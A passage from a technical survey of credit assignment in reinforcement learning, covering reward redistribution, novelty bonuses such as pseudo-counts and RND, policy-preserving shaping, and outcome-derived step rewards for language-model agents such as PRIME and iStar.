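*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* trains a network to predict each individual reward, rather than the whole return, as a sum of contributions from earlier states plus a term for the current state. When the agent enters a state, it receives that state's learned contribution as a bonus. In the key-to-door task, the term for the current state can account for the reward from the apples, while the contribution from holding the key accounts for the reward at the door. This bonus is added to the task reward, so the method does not preserve the total reward and has no guarantee of return equivalence.

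Causal redistribution filters the network's input. Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a causal model to remove the parts of the state that do not affect the reward, according to *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). With fewer irrelevant inputs, the network has fewer ways to fit the returns by coincidence.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, change the unit that receives the reward. Their method, Diaster, cuts an episode at a random step c and trains a recurrent network so that its scores for the two pieces add up to the return:

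R_sub(steps before c) + R_sub(steps from c on) ≈ R(τ)

Each possible cut of an episode gives a different equation. The reward for a step is the score of the episode up to and including that step, minus the score up to the step before, much as in RUDDER. This reward depends on the whole history, so Diaster trains a second network to predict its average from the current state and action alone. The agent performed worse on all four robots used for this test when it learned directly from the history-dependent differences.

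Diaster learned faster than uniform redistribution and randomised decomposition on most of seven MuJoCo tasks, with five seeds each, but did slightly worse than both on HumanoidStandup. It beat RUDDER on all seven. Lin and colleagues also varied the number of cuts and found that one or five worked best. The method did poorly with no cuts, when the network learns only to predict whole returns, and with a cut after every step, when it becomes ordinary least squares.

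Qu and colleagues use a language model to choose the features. Their method, LaRe, describes the task to GPT-4o and asks it to write a program that turns the state into a few relevant quantities, such as a robot's height and how safely it is moving. GPT-4o writes several candidates and combines them into one program, which LaRe runs on random states, sending any errors back to GPT-4o. A small network then learns by least squares to turn these quantities into rewards.

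For HumanoidStandup, the programs reduced 376 state variables to an average of between five and six. The inputs' average correlation with the true reward for each step rose from 0.20 to 0.49. On four MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each, LaRe learned faster and reached better policies than least squares, uniform redistribution, randomised decomposition and Diaster. On some tasks, it matched or beat an agent that received the true reward at every step. MuJoCo's reward functions are public, so they may have been in GPT-4o's training data, which would make these tasks easier than unfamiliar ones. The researchers also tested LaRe on a new task they designed.

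The results do not support an overall ranking of these methods because the tests use different baselines and learning algorithms. *Latent Reward* has the broadest comparison among the recent papers but omits RUDDER and the causal method. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025), which predicts both a mean and a standard deviation for each step's reward, uses randomised decomposition as its only baseline. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) has a language model judge each step against the agent's current subgoal instead of the whole task, and uses RUDDER and LaRe as baselines. Uniform redistribution was a strong baseline with the SAC algorithm in Ren and colleagues' experiments but did poorly with TD3 in Qu and colleagues' experiments.

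*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* uses a test closer to the original problem, a watch-repair task adapted from an example in *RUDDER*. The agent decides at the start whether to repair a watch and learns 50 steps later whether that was worthwhile. The method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action. If a statistical test shows that how often a part changes depends on the action, the method treats that part as under the agent's control and averages the returns that followed the decisions affecting it.

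Over 20 seeds, this method found the true causal structure every time and needed an average of 1,532 episodes to reach about 95% correct decisions, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. The task is ideal for such a test because it has only two actions, one decision that matters and a small state that the agent can see in full. The comparison used a new implementation of RUDDER with only 16 memory units, so the gap may not hold for larger versions.

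### When the guarantee holds

RUDDER's correction makes the redistributed rewards sum exactly to the original return, however inaccurate the LSTM is. If the LSTM always predicts zero, the correction contains the whole return, and the agent is back to learning from the delayed reward. A poor predictor of this kind wastes time but does not change the best policy.

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) conserves the total in the same way when it divides a conversation's reward among the turns. It gives turn t the reward

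r′ₜ = rₜ + Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁, with Φ₀ = Φ_T = 0

The last turn therefore receives the full return minus the credit already assigned. This is also the formula for potential-based shaping without discounting. If Φₜ is the action value at every earlier step, the last difference cancels the original reward at the end on average, and shaping gives RUDDER's ideal redistribution. This contradicts Arjona-Medina and colleagues' argument that shaping cannot give an optimal redistribution because it keeps that reward. The slow learning with shaping in Trace-Back therefore comes from the potentials and learners used in that test, not from a general limit on shaping.

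RUDDER's Atari version is further from the theorem than the version used in the small tasks. It assigns rewards while a game is still in progress, and it splits games into pieces of 512 steps, using PPO's value estimate for whatever comes after each piece. It also mixes advantages from the redistributed and original rewards, giving the redistributed reward more weight when the LSTM predicts well. An error of 2 or more in the final prediction, on a scale where the largest return so far counts as 10, switches the redistributed reward off. This is a sensible protection against false rewards, but the proof of return equivalence does not cover the mixture.

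Least squares, randomised decomposition, Diaster and LaRe have no correction term. The agent trains on the predicted rewards alone, and these add up to the return only as well as the model fits. A small error does limited damage if it is small for every policy. Let J be a policy's true expected return and Ĵ its predicted one, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If π* is the best policy and π̂ is the best one according to the model, then

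J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε

The agent therefore loses at most 2ε. But training makes the error small only on recorded episodes, and the agent looks for behaviour with a high predicted reward, even if that behaviour may not be in the records.

This can go wrong in the corridor. Suppose the model fits every recorded episode perfectly by giving 1/9 to the pick-up and to each later move to the right with the key. If it gives nothing for moves to the left, an agent that takes the key and then steps right and left for 100 moves collects 50 × 1/9 ≈ 5.6 for the moves to the right alone. If the time limit then ends the episode, the task return is zero. Once this episode enters the records, the loss is large and training on it can correct the model. Until then, the learned reward favours pacing over opening the door, as the designer's faulty bonus did earlier. With RUDDER's correction,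 the same episode would have ended with a penalty that brought the total back to zero.

Discounting can break return equivalence even when redistribution preserves the total reward exactly. Suppose an agent chooses between two plans that each take 100 steps and give rewards of 1 and 1.5 at the end. A discount factor of 0.99 shrinks both rewards equally, so the agent prefers the second plan. If redistribution moves the first plan's reward to its first step but leaves the second plan's reward at the end, the discounted values are 1 and about 0.55, and the agent prefers the worse plan. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), which moves rewards back along a chain of explanations and keeps their total, allows the learning algorithm to discount them afterwards. The standard objective in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* is also discounted.

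Even with an exact total and no discounting, return equivalence concerns which policy is best and does not ensure that the agent finds it. The redistribution changes as the LSTM learns, so the agent's reward keeps changing during training. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that standard results can show that the two learning processes converge together, but that convergence to an optimal policy is difficult to prove.

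## Bonuses for novelty when no reward has yet been found

RUDDER, PGRD and LIRPG all learn from the task reward, so they have no useful signal until the agent first earns some, which can take a long time. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent that acts at random in Montezuma's Revenge finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

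A novelty bonus, like the one in ExploRS, does not depend on the task reward, so it rewards some actions more than others from the first episode.

### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus uses N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s:

b(s) = β / √N(s)

The constant β sets the size of the bonus, which is β on the first visit and a tenth of that on the hundredth. In the corridor with the key, an agent receives 0.1β on its hundredth visit to cell 1, but β when it first reaches cell 5. Picking up the key changes the state, so the agent then receives fresh bonuses all the way to the door.

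The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√N because the uncertainty in an average of N observations does too, so it reflects how wrong the agent's estimates could still be. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, note that when such a bonus uses counts of state-action pairs, researchers can prove a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy in a finite time. They also cite a proof that no bonus bounded by β/N can guarantee near-optimal learning. A bonus of β/N falls to a hundredth of β after 100 visits, so the agent may abandon a good action too early.

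Counting does not work directly on video games, where almost every screen differs from all earlier ones in some detail. Bellemare and colleagues therefore use a density model, which trains on each screen the agent sees and gives every screen a probability. Let ρ be a screen's probability before the model trains on it and ρ′ its probability just afterwards. For a model that simply counted, these would be

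ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

where N̂ is the screen's count and n̂ is the total. Solving for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose ρ is 2%. If training on the screen once more raises ρ to 3%, the pseudo-count is about 2. If it raises ρ only to 2.1%, the pseudo-count is about 20. A screen counts as familiar when training on it again barely changes ρ, even if the agent has seen only similar screens and never that one.

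Training the density model on a screen must not lower that screen's probability, because the pseudo-count would then be negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the model's learning rate must decay over time. A model that always moves 1% of the way towards the latest screen can never produce a pseudo-count above 99, so the bonus would never fall below about a tenth of β.

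Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to a deep Q-learning agent. Within 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent learned to travel through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and by 100 million frames one run consistently scored 6,600 points. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero.

### Rewarding prediction errors

An agent can also earn a bonus when it fails to predict what happens next. Pathak and colleagues introduced the best-known version, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), in 2017. As Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe it, ICM trains three networks on the agent's own experience. An encoder turns each state s into a list of features φ(s). An inverse model uses the features of two consecutive states to predict which action the agent took between them. A forward model uses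 the current features and the action to predict the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁). The bonus is the forward model's error:

b = ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The encoder learns from the inverse model's task, so it tends to keep what the agent's actions influence and drop the rest, such as clouds drifting in the background. The bonus shrinks as the forward model learns to predict transitions the agent has often experienced.

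Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, does not predict the future at all. It starts with a target network f, whose random weights never change. A second network, f̂, trains on the screens the agent visits to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is again the error:

b = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The target's output has no meaning and only gives the predictor something to learn about each screen. The predictor does better on screens like those it has trained on. It could learn to copy the target everywhere, which would remove the bonus from places the agent had never seen. To check for this, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of examples rose, so the error measured unfamiliarity.

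The target network in RND cannot adapt to its inputs, so Burda and colleagues rescale every screen before either network receives it. They also divide the bonus by a running estimate of the spread in bonus returns, because prediction errors vary widely between games and during training. When they collect experience from more copies of a game at once, they train the predictor on only part of that experience so that the bonus does not fade before the policy can use it.

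### Scores on hard Atari games

Burda and colleagues tested RND on six Atari games with rare rewards, using PPO and the separate value estimates described earlier. They compared it with PPO alone and with a version whose predictor had to predict features of the next screen from the current screen and action, much like ICM's forward model. Most of the agents trained for almost two billion frames. These are the average final scores:

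| Game | PPO | Next-screen prediction | RND | Average human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

RND made a large difference in three of the games. In Pitfall! no agent found a positive reward, so a novelty bonus does not guarantee a first success.

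RND also did poorly when the agent had to give up immediate reward for a later goal. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the player must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors that give a reward immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to offset the lost reward, and the agent rarely found the right strategy by chance.

### The same bonuses on one agent

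Studies of novelty bonuses have often used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so their scores do not show how much the bonus itself contributed. Taïga and colleagues therefore added several bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, an improved form of deep Q-learning. The baseline explored by ε-greedy action selection, which takes a random action a small fraction of the time. The researchers tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, trained for 200 million frames and averaged five runs:

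| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | ICM | RND |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,246 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 19,422 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 1,684 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −7 | −36 | −2 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 |

Researchers had classed these seven Atari games as the hardest to explore. The bonuses clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge but gave no consistent benefit in the other six. Across all 60 Atari games, gains in some roughly equalled losses in others. For example, pseudo-counts raised the score in Seaquest from 16,045 to 27,028, while RND lowered the score in Chopper Command from 12,578 to 2,675.

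Neither tuning on five other games nor training for a billion frames changed the overall result. Among the hard games, the longer training improved only RND's score in Montezuma's Revenge. NoisyNets, which adds learned noise to the network's weights instead of using a bonus, gave the most consistent improvement across the 60 games, although it scored only 2,435 in Montezuma's Revenge.

Scores on Venture depend heavily on the underlying agent. Without a bonus, PPO scored nothing, but Rainbow scored 1,592 with occasional random actions. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the bonus's benefit because it replays rare, informative experiences more often. Their comparison left out RND's separate value estimates and its longer discount horizon for the task reward, so it tests only the bonus formula, not Burda and colleagues' complete method.

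An agent can also score highly in Montezuma's Revenge without novelty bonuses. Taïga and colleagues cite a score of 400,000 for Go-Explore, a 2019 method that returns to promising states it has already reached and explores from there.

### The noisy television

A bonus for prediction errors relies on the errors shrinking with experience, but they never disappear if the outcome is random. Suppose a coin flip produces 0 or 1. The best prediction is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 every time. With γ = 0.99, flipping the coin forever earns a total discounted bonus of 25, so an agent whose task reward is 1 for opening a door would earn more by continuing to flip.

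Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television that shows random images. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, cite an experiment in which an agent rewarded for prediction errors became "addicted" to such a screen. ICM's encoder may filter out a television the agent cannot affect. But if the agent can change the channel, the picture helps the inverse model identify the action, so training favors an encoder that keeps it.

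The same problem explains the score of 400 for next-screen prediction in Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues ran the game with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. Near the edge of a room, this makes it impossible to predict whether the character's next step will take it into the next room. By the end of training, the agent was moving back and forth between two rooms and collecting the bonus for these prediction errors. The two methods differed only in what the predictor had to predict, so the comparison is good evidence that the prediction target caused this behaviour. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!.

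One remedy is to reward the improvement in a prediction instead of its error. The agent then gets no bonus from the coin once the predictor has settled on 0.5. Burda and colleagues note that such methods tend to need too much computation for large-scale use. Bellemare and colleagues show that one common measure of improvement, information gain, is never larger than 1/N̂, so a bonus based on it can also fade too quickly.

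RND avoids the problem of random outcomes because the target always gives the same output for the same screen. A television showing static can still distract the agent, because it almost never repeats an image and the bonus lasts until the predictor has learned to generalise across static. The bonus can also draw the agent to danger. In Montezuma's Revenge, once the agent had collected the task rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments kept their bonus because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

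### How a novelty bonus changes the best policy

A bonus that fades for good distorts the agent's goal only temporarily, but many bonuses reset every episode. Forbes and colleagues used one in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. The bonus was α/n(s), where n(s) counts visits to state s within the current episode. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, entering a cell for the first time in an episode adds a bonus of 0.025, while reaching the goal one step later reduces its discounted value by only about 0.005. The agent therefore gets a higher return by wandering before it finishes, however well it knows the grid.

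Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays the bonus Fₜ as usual and takes it all back on the last step. In an episode of N steps, numbered from 0, the last bonus is

F′ = −Σₙ γⁿ⁺¹⁻ᴺ Fₙ, summed over all the earlier steps

Suppose an episode has three steps, γ = 0.9, and the agent receives bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two steps. The last step then subtracts 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 ≈ 1.79. Discounted to the start, the bonuses add up to 1 + 0.45 − 0.81 × 1.79 = 0. From any later step, the remaining bonuses add up to the negative of those already received, adjusted for discounting, and the agent's next action cannot change that sum. The best policy therefore stays the same, as long as no bonus depends on actions the agent takes after receiving it. This result extends the shaping theorem to bonuses that depend on the agent's whole history.

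A bonus that always adds up to zero over an episode can still make the agent explore until it learns about the large penalty at the end that cancels the earlier bonuses. That penalty can also teach the agent that the last states of an episode are bad, although one of them may be the goal. A normalised version of PBIM reduces this effect by subtracting the average bonus at each step.

| DoorKey setting | Method | Steps to converge | Average episode length afterwards |
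|---|---|---:|---:|
| α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Normalised PBIM | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Plain bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 |
| α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Normalised PBIM | 1.67 million | 36.4 |
| α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 |

With the larger bonus, PBIM led to shorter episodes and much faster learning, while the unnormalised version and the agent without a bonus never converged. With the smaller bonus, PBIM was slightly slower than the plain bonus. Forbes and colleagues attribute this to the agent learning, before it had solved the task, that the bonus would later be subtracted.

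PBIM failed in a much longer game, Montezuma's Revenge. When Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to RND there in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, the agent never earned any task reward. The final penalty is the episode's discounted bonus return divided by γᴺ⁻¹, which makes it about 23,000 times as large as that return when γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000 steps. The size of this penalty explains the failure, although the researchers ran each version of PBIM only once.

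They also tested two other methods that preserve the best policy. GRM subtracts each bonus a fixed number of steps after adding it. A delay of one step worked best, but the agent still scored significantly lower than with plain RND. PIES gradually reduces the bonus to zero, in this case by the middle of training. The agent did well early on, but its performance dropped as the bonus disappeared, and it never recovered.

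ADOPS changes a bonus only when the bonus would otherwise make the agent prefer a worse action to a better one. It detects this using separate critics for the task reward and the bonus. If an action is worse than the policy's average for the task, ADOPS reduces its bonus just enough to keep the action's combined value below average too. If an action is at least average, ADOPS raises its bonus where necessary to keep the combined value at or above average.

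The critics are unreliable early in training, particularly before the agent has found any reward. A variant called ADOPES therefore starts with the plain bonus and phases in the corrections. Over 20 runs on a single game, it scored significantly higher than RND (p = 0.038). The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy when a nearly identical one is clearly better.

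### Novelty as the value of information

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) starts from how an ideal learner would explore. The learner does not know which environment it is in, but it has a prior probability for each possibility. Its state combines the physical state s with the history h of everything it has observed. This gives a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which learning something new counts as a change of state. The best policy for the BAMDP explores exactly as much as is worthwhile.

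The value of a state in the BAMDP has two parts:

V*(s,h) = [V*(s,h) − V*(s,h₀)] + V*(s,h₀)

Here h₀ is the history before any learning. The bracketed term is the value of information, or how much the learner's knowledge raises its expected return from s. The last term is the value of opportunity, or how promising s looked from the start. A bonus for being near the goal signals opportunity, and a novelty bonus signals information. Searching an empty part of a maze has information value because the learner can then search elsewhere. Watching random television adds to the learner's history without raising its expected return, so it has no information value. The noisy-television problem arises because prediction error is a poor measure of information value.

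To prevent such a bonus from changing the best policy, Lidayan and colleagues use a potential φ that depends on the history:

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

They prove that this form preserves the best learning algorithm for any prior, and that no other form does so in general. For ordinary reinforcement learning, where the aim is a good final policy, they also require the potential φ to be bounded and never to fall during training. Eventually φ can rise only slightly further, so the bonus can favour one policy over another only slightly. The policy with the highest shaped return is then close to the best one for the task.

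They tested this on a choice among 100 levers, one of which paid a reward of 10. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. With γ = 0.9, pulling a new lever earned 0.9 more than repeating an old one, and this advantage disappeared once the agent had tried them all. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the one that paid. An agent rewarded instead for varying its actions kept switching between the paying lever and the others.

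In the MountainCar task, an agent given a direct bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential was harmless but did not help, perhaps because the car lost its bonus each time it rolled back. A smoothed record of the greatest distance so far worked better as a potential, and the agent learned to reach the goal sooner. These tests are small, and a designer has to choose each potential by hand.

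Lidayan and colleagues also criticise PBIM for cancelling every bonus at the end of an episode, since what the agent has learned remains useful in the next one. For curiosity bonuses, they suggest a potential equal to the forward model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. The agent cannot raise this accuracy indefinitely by watching television.

### Novelty bonuses for language models

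Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all the answers that GRPO compares are wrong, the model has nothing to learn from.

*Count Counts* (2025) adds a pseudo-count bonus to GRPO. Its method, MERCI, relies on the fact that the effect of a language model's actions is known in advance, because choosing a word adds that word to the text. The model therefore has to explore only to find which lines of reasoning earn a reward, not to learn how its environment works.

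Counting lines of reasoning is harder than counting cells in a grid. *CDE* (2025) tried converting each line of reasoning into a sentence embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), sorting the embeddings into bins and counting how many fell into each. The embeddings did not distinguish well between different ways of reasoning, so the counts were a poor guide to exploration. CDE instead takes its novelty signals from the policy and the critic.

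*ExTra* (2026) compares each answer's embedding with those of earlier answers and other answers in the same group, and gives a novelty bonus only if the answer is correct. This avoids rewarding novel wrong answers, but it also means the bonus cannot lead the model to a first success. For problems where every answer in the group is wrong, ExTra uses a separate procedure that generates new answers from partial ones.

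ExTra adds the bonus after GRPO has normalised the rewards within each group. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are correct and four of them earn a novelty bonus of 0.01. If the algorithm added the bonus first, GRPO would subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation of 0.005. This would turn the 0.01 difference into scores of +1 and −1, the same scores that four correct and four wrong answers would get without a bonus.

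## Step rewards learned from outcomes in language-model agents

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn, it writes some reasoning and an action, such as a web search or a command, and the environment returns a result. Zhang gives typical lengths of 5 to 20 turns for shopping on a simulated website and 20 to more than 100 turns for fixing bugs in real software, where a single attempt can reach 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent usually receives a single reward at the end, 1 for success or 0 for failure. Several methods use this reward to calculate a reward for each token or turn, without anyone labeling the steps.

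### One advantage for the whole attempt

The usual starting point is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. It has no critic and compares several attempts at the same task. Attempt i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a shopping agent makes four attempts to buy a red lamp for under $30, and only the first succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.

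GRPO gives every token the advantage of its whole attempt. If the agent opened a useless page in the first attempt, the update encourages that as strongly as the search that found the lamp. If the second attempt began with the same good search but ended with a blue lamp, the update from that attempt discourages the search. RLOO, a close relative, subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward. This gives an advantage of +1 for the first attempt and −0.33 for the second, but every token in an attempt still gets the same advantage.

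As with REINFORCE, these errors average out over enough attempts, but it is less clear how many a long task needs. Zhang estimates that the signal for each action is about 100 times weaker with 100 turns than with one, but says elsewhere that no such rule holds for every task. In experiments with RAGEN, a training framework for agents, agents trained on whole-attempt rewards ended up repeating the same actions.

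### Labels from the model's own continuations

A process reward model is a network that scores each step of an answer. People can label steps to train it, but this is slow and expensive. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, gets the labels from outcomes instead. Yuan, Li and colleagues describe the method in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). After each step of a solution to a maths problem, a language model writes eight continuations, and a program checks their final answers. The step's label is either the fraction of continuations that are correct, or 1 if any of them is correct and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight are correct, the label is 0.375 under the first rule and 1 under the second. The process reward model then learns to predict these labels.

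Both labels can be wrong. A bad step gets a 1 if even one continuation recovers from it, and a good step on a hard problem can get a 0 because the model fails to finish the solution.

Producing the labels also takes a lot of computation. A solution with ten steps needs 80 continuations, and Yuan and colleagues calculate that the whole process takes 38.8 times as much computation as training a reward model on outcomes alone. They built their own version of Math-Shepherd and used it to pick the best of 64 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. This raised accuracy on problems from the MATH benchmark from 44.6% for a single answer to 52.8%. The test measures how well the reward model ranks finished answers, which may differ from how well it works as a reward for training.

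VinePPO (2025) uses continuations without training a network to predict them. According to Zhang, it stops at position t of an answer, samples K continuations with the current policy and averages their rewards. The average, V̂ₜ, replaces the PPO critic's estimate, and the advantage is the answer's final reward minus V̂ₜ. Suppose a correct answer had a 25% success rate before its second step and 75% before its third. The second step gets an advantage of 0.75 and the third gets 0.25, so a step gets less credit when success was already likely. The estimates always reflect the current policy, but each position scored requires K extra continuations. The VinePPO paper reports better results than PPO on the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH.

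Sampling continuations is harder for agents. After a web search or a command, the program has to return the environment to the same state before each new continuation. Zhang notes that resetting an environment can take seconds to minutes, and that a live web page may have changed in the meantime. AgentPRM (2025) therefore trains a critic by temporal-difference learning, which reportedly needed about an eighth as much experience as sampling continuations.

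### A step reward from two language models

Yuan and colleagues found a way to get step rewards without any continuations. They start with two copies of a language model. One of them, π_ref, stays fixed, and training changes the other, π_φ. The score of a finished answer y is

r_φ(y) = β log [ π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ]

The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The constant β sets its scale, and the experiments used 0.05. Training adjusts φ so that the score predicts the outcome l, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

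L = −l log σ(r_φ(y)) − (1 − l) log[1 − σ(r_φ(y))]

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Minimising this loss raises the scores of correct answers and lowers those of wrong ones.

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

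r_φ(y) = Σₜ β log [ π_φ(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

Each term is the reward for one token, and the reward for a longer step is the sum of its tokens' rewards. These are called implicit rewards because training never fits them directly.

These terms also have a meaning as values. Let qₜ be the sum of the first t terms, and suppose π_ref writes the rest of the answer from there. Averaged over all the possible endings,

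E[ π_φ(y)/π_ref(y) ] = π_φ(y₁…yₜ) / π_ref(y₁…yₜ)

The endings drop out because each one's ratio, weighted by its probability under π_ref, is just its probability under π_φ, and those probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of both sides and multiplying by β gives

qₜ = β log E[ exp(r_φ(y)/β) ]

So qₜ is a kind of average of the final scores that are still possible. It approaches the ordinary average when β is large and the highest of these scores when β is close to zero. The reward for a token is the change in this value, qₜ − qₜ₋₁, much as in RUDDER's ideal redistribution.

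The derivation holds for any π_φ, trained or not, because it concerns only the model's own scores. Whether a step's reward reflects its effect on the real outcome depends on the model's training.

In the corridor, suppose the reference agent picks up the key half the time and makes every other move with certainty. Training on outcomes might raise the probability of the pick-up to 0.9 under π_φ. With β = 0.05, picking up the key then gets a reward of 0.05 × log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.029, and walking past it gets 0.05 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −0.080. The later moves cannot get a positive reward, because their probability is already 1. A least-squares model could spread the credit for a success over those moves, but here the credit has to go to the pick-up. It is less certain which moves get the blame for a failure, since π_φ can also lower a failed run's score by making its later moves less likely.

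Yuan and colleagues compared this method with their version of Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems and answers. They used each to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers from three language models. Average accuracy was 47.8% with Math-Shepherd and 48.4% with the loss above. It rose to 50.4% with DPO (direct preference optimisation), a loss that compares a correct answer with a wrong one. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the results.

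A π_φ that is useful for scoring another model's steps may be poor at solving problems itself. After training with DPO, its own accuracy on MATH problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. Methods that use π_φ in reinforcement learning therefore usually keep it separate from the policy.

### PRIME: a reward for every token

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because the policy's answers become unlike those the reward model was trained on. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep training the reward model along with the policy. Their method, PRIME, needs only the outcomes already used to train the policy.

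The policy, π_φ and π_ref all start as the same model, so every token's reward is zero at first. In each round, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems and a program checks them. PRIME leaves out problems that are too easy or too hard, scores the tokens of the remaining answers with π_φ, and trains π_φ on the outcomes. The advantage of token t in answer i has two parts:

Aₜ = Σₛ≥ₜ γˢ⁻ᵗ [ r_φ(yₛ) − b ] + [ rᵢ − average outcome of the other answers ]

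In the first part, b is the average token reward in the other answers, and each token gets credit for its own implicit reward and those of the tokens after it. The second part is RLOO.

Cui and colleagues tested PRIME on a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had already received some supervised training. They measured accuracy on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks. Average accuracy was 28.8% before reinforcement learning. After 240 steps, it was 36.9% with RLOO using outcome rewards alone and 41.0% with PRIME, which reached 43.9% after 592 steps. PRIME was still ahead by 3.7% in a longer comparison of 800 steps. It also improved results when combined with REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO.

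PRIME reached the same training reward as RLOO in 40% as many steps, but each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, which is 28% longer (the paper gives 24%). PRIME therefore completes about 187 steps in the time RLOO takes for 240. PRIME's average test accuracy rose from 36.5% at step 160 to 41.0% at step 240, so its lead over RLOO at equal training time was probably smaller than the 4.1 points at equal steps.

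Cui and colleagues found that updating the reward model mattered, because one trained in advance and then frozen became steadily worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. A reward model that started as a copy of the policy worked better than one they had first trained on 500,000 additional examples, even when they kept updating both.

Another test used the same π_φ either as a reward or as a baseline, in place of a critic. Without discounting, the two advantages are

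as a baseline: r − qₜ₋₁

as a reward: r + q_T − qₜ₋₁

Training with the reward version gave much better results. The two versions differ only by q_T, the model's score for the whole answer, which is the same for every token. The improvement in this comparison therefore came from an extra score for the whole answer, not from finer credit within it. This extra score also means that PRIME can change which answers are best, as can a potential that is not zero at the end of an episode.

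### iStar: a reward for every turn

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted the idea to agents. They argue that separate rewards for thousands of tokens add too much noise over a long interaction. Their method, iStar, gives one reward to each turn:

r(aₜ) = β log [ π_φ(aₜ | history) / π_old(aₜ | history) ]

Here aₜ is everything the agent writes in the turn, including its reasoning, and π_old is the policy that produced the attempts. The reference policy therefore changes throughout training, whereas PRIME's stays fixed.

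The reward model learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, one good (τ⁺) and one bad (τ⁻). If r(τ) is the sum of the turn rewards in an attempt, the loss is

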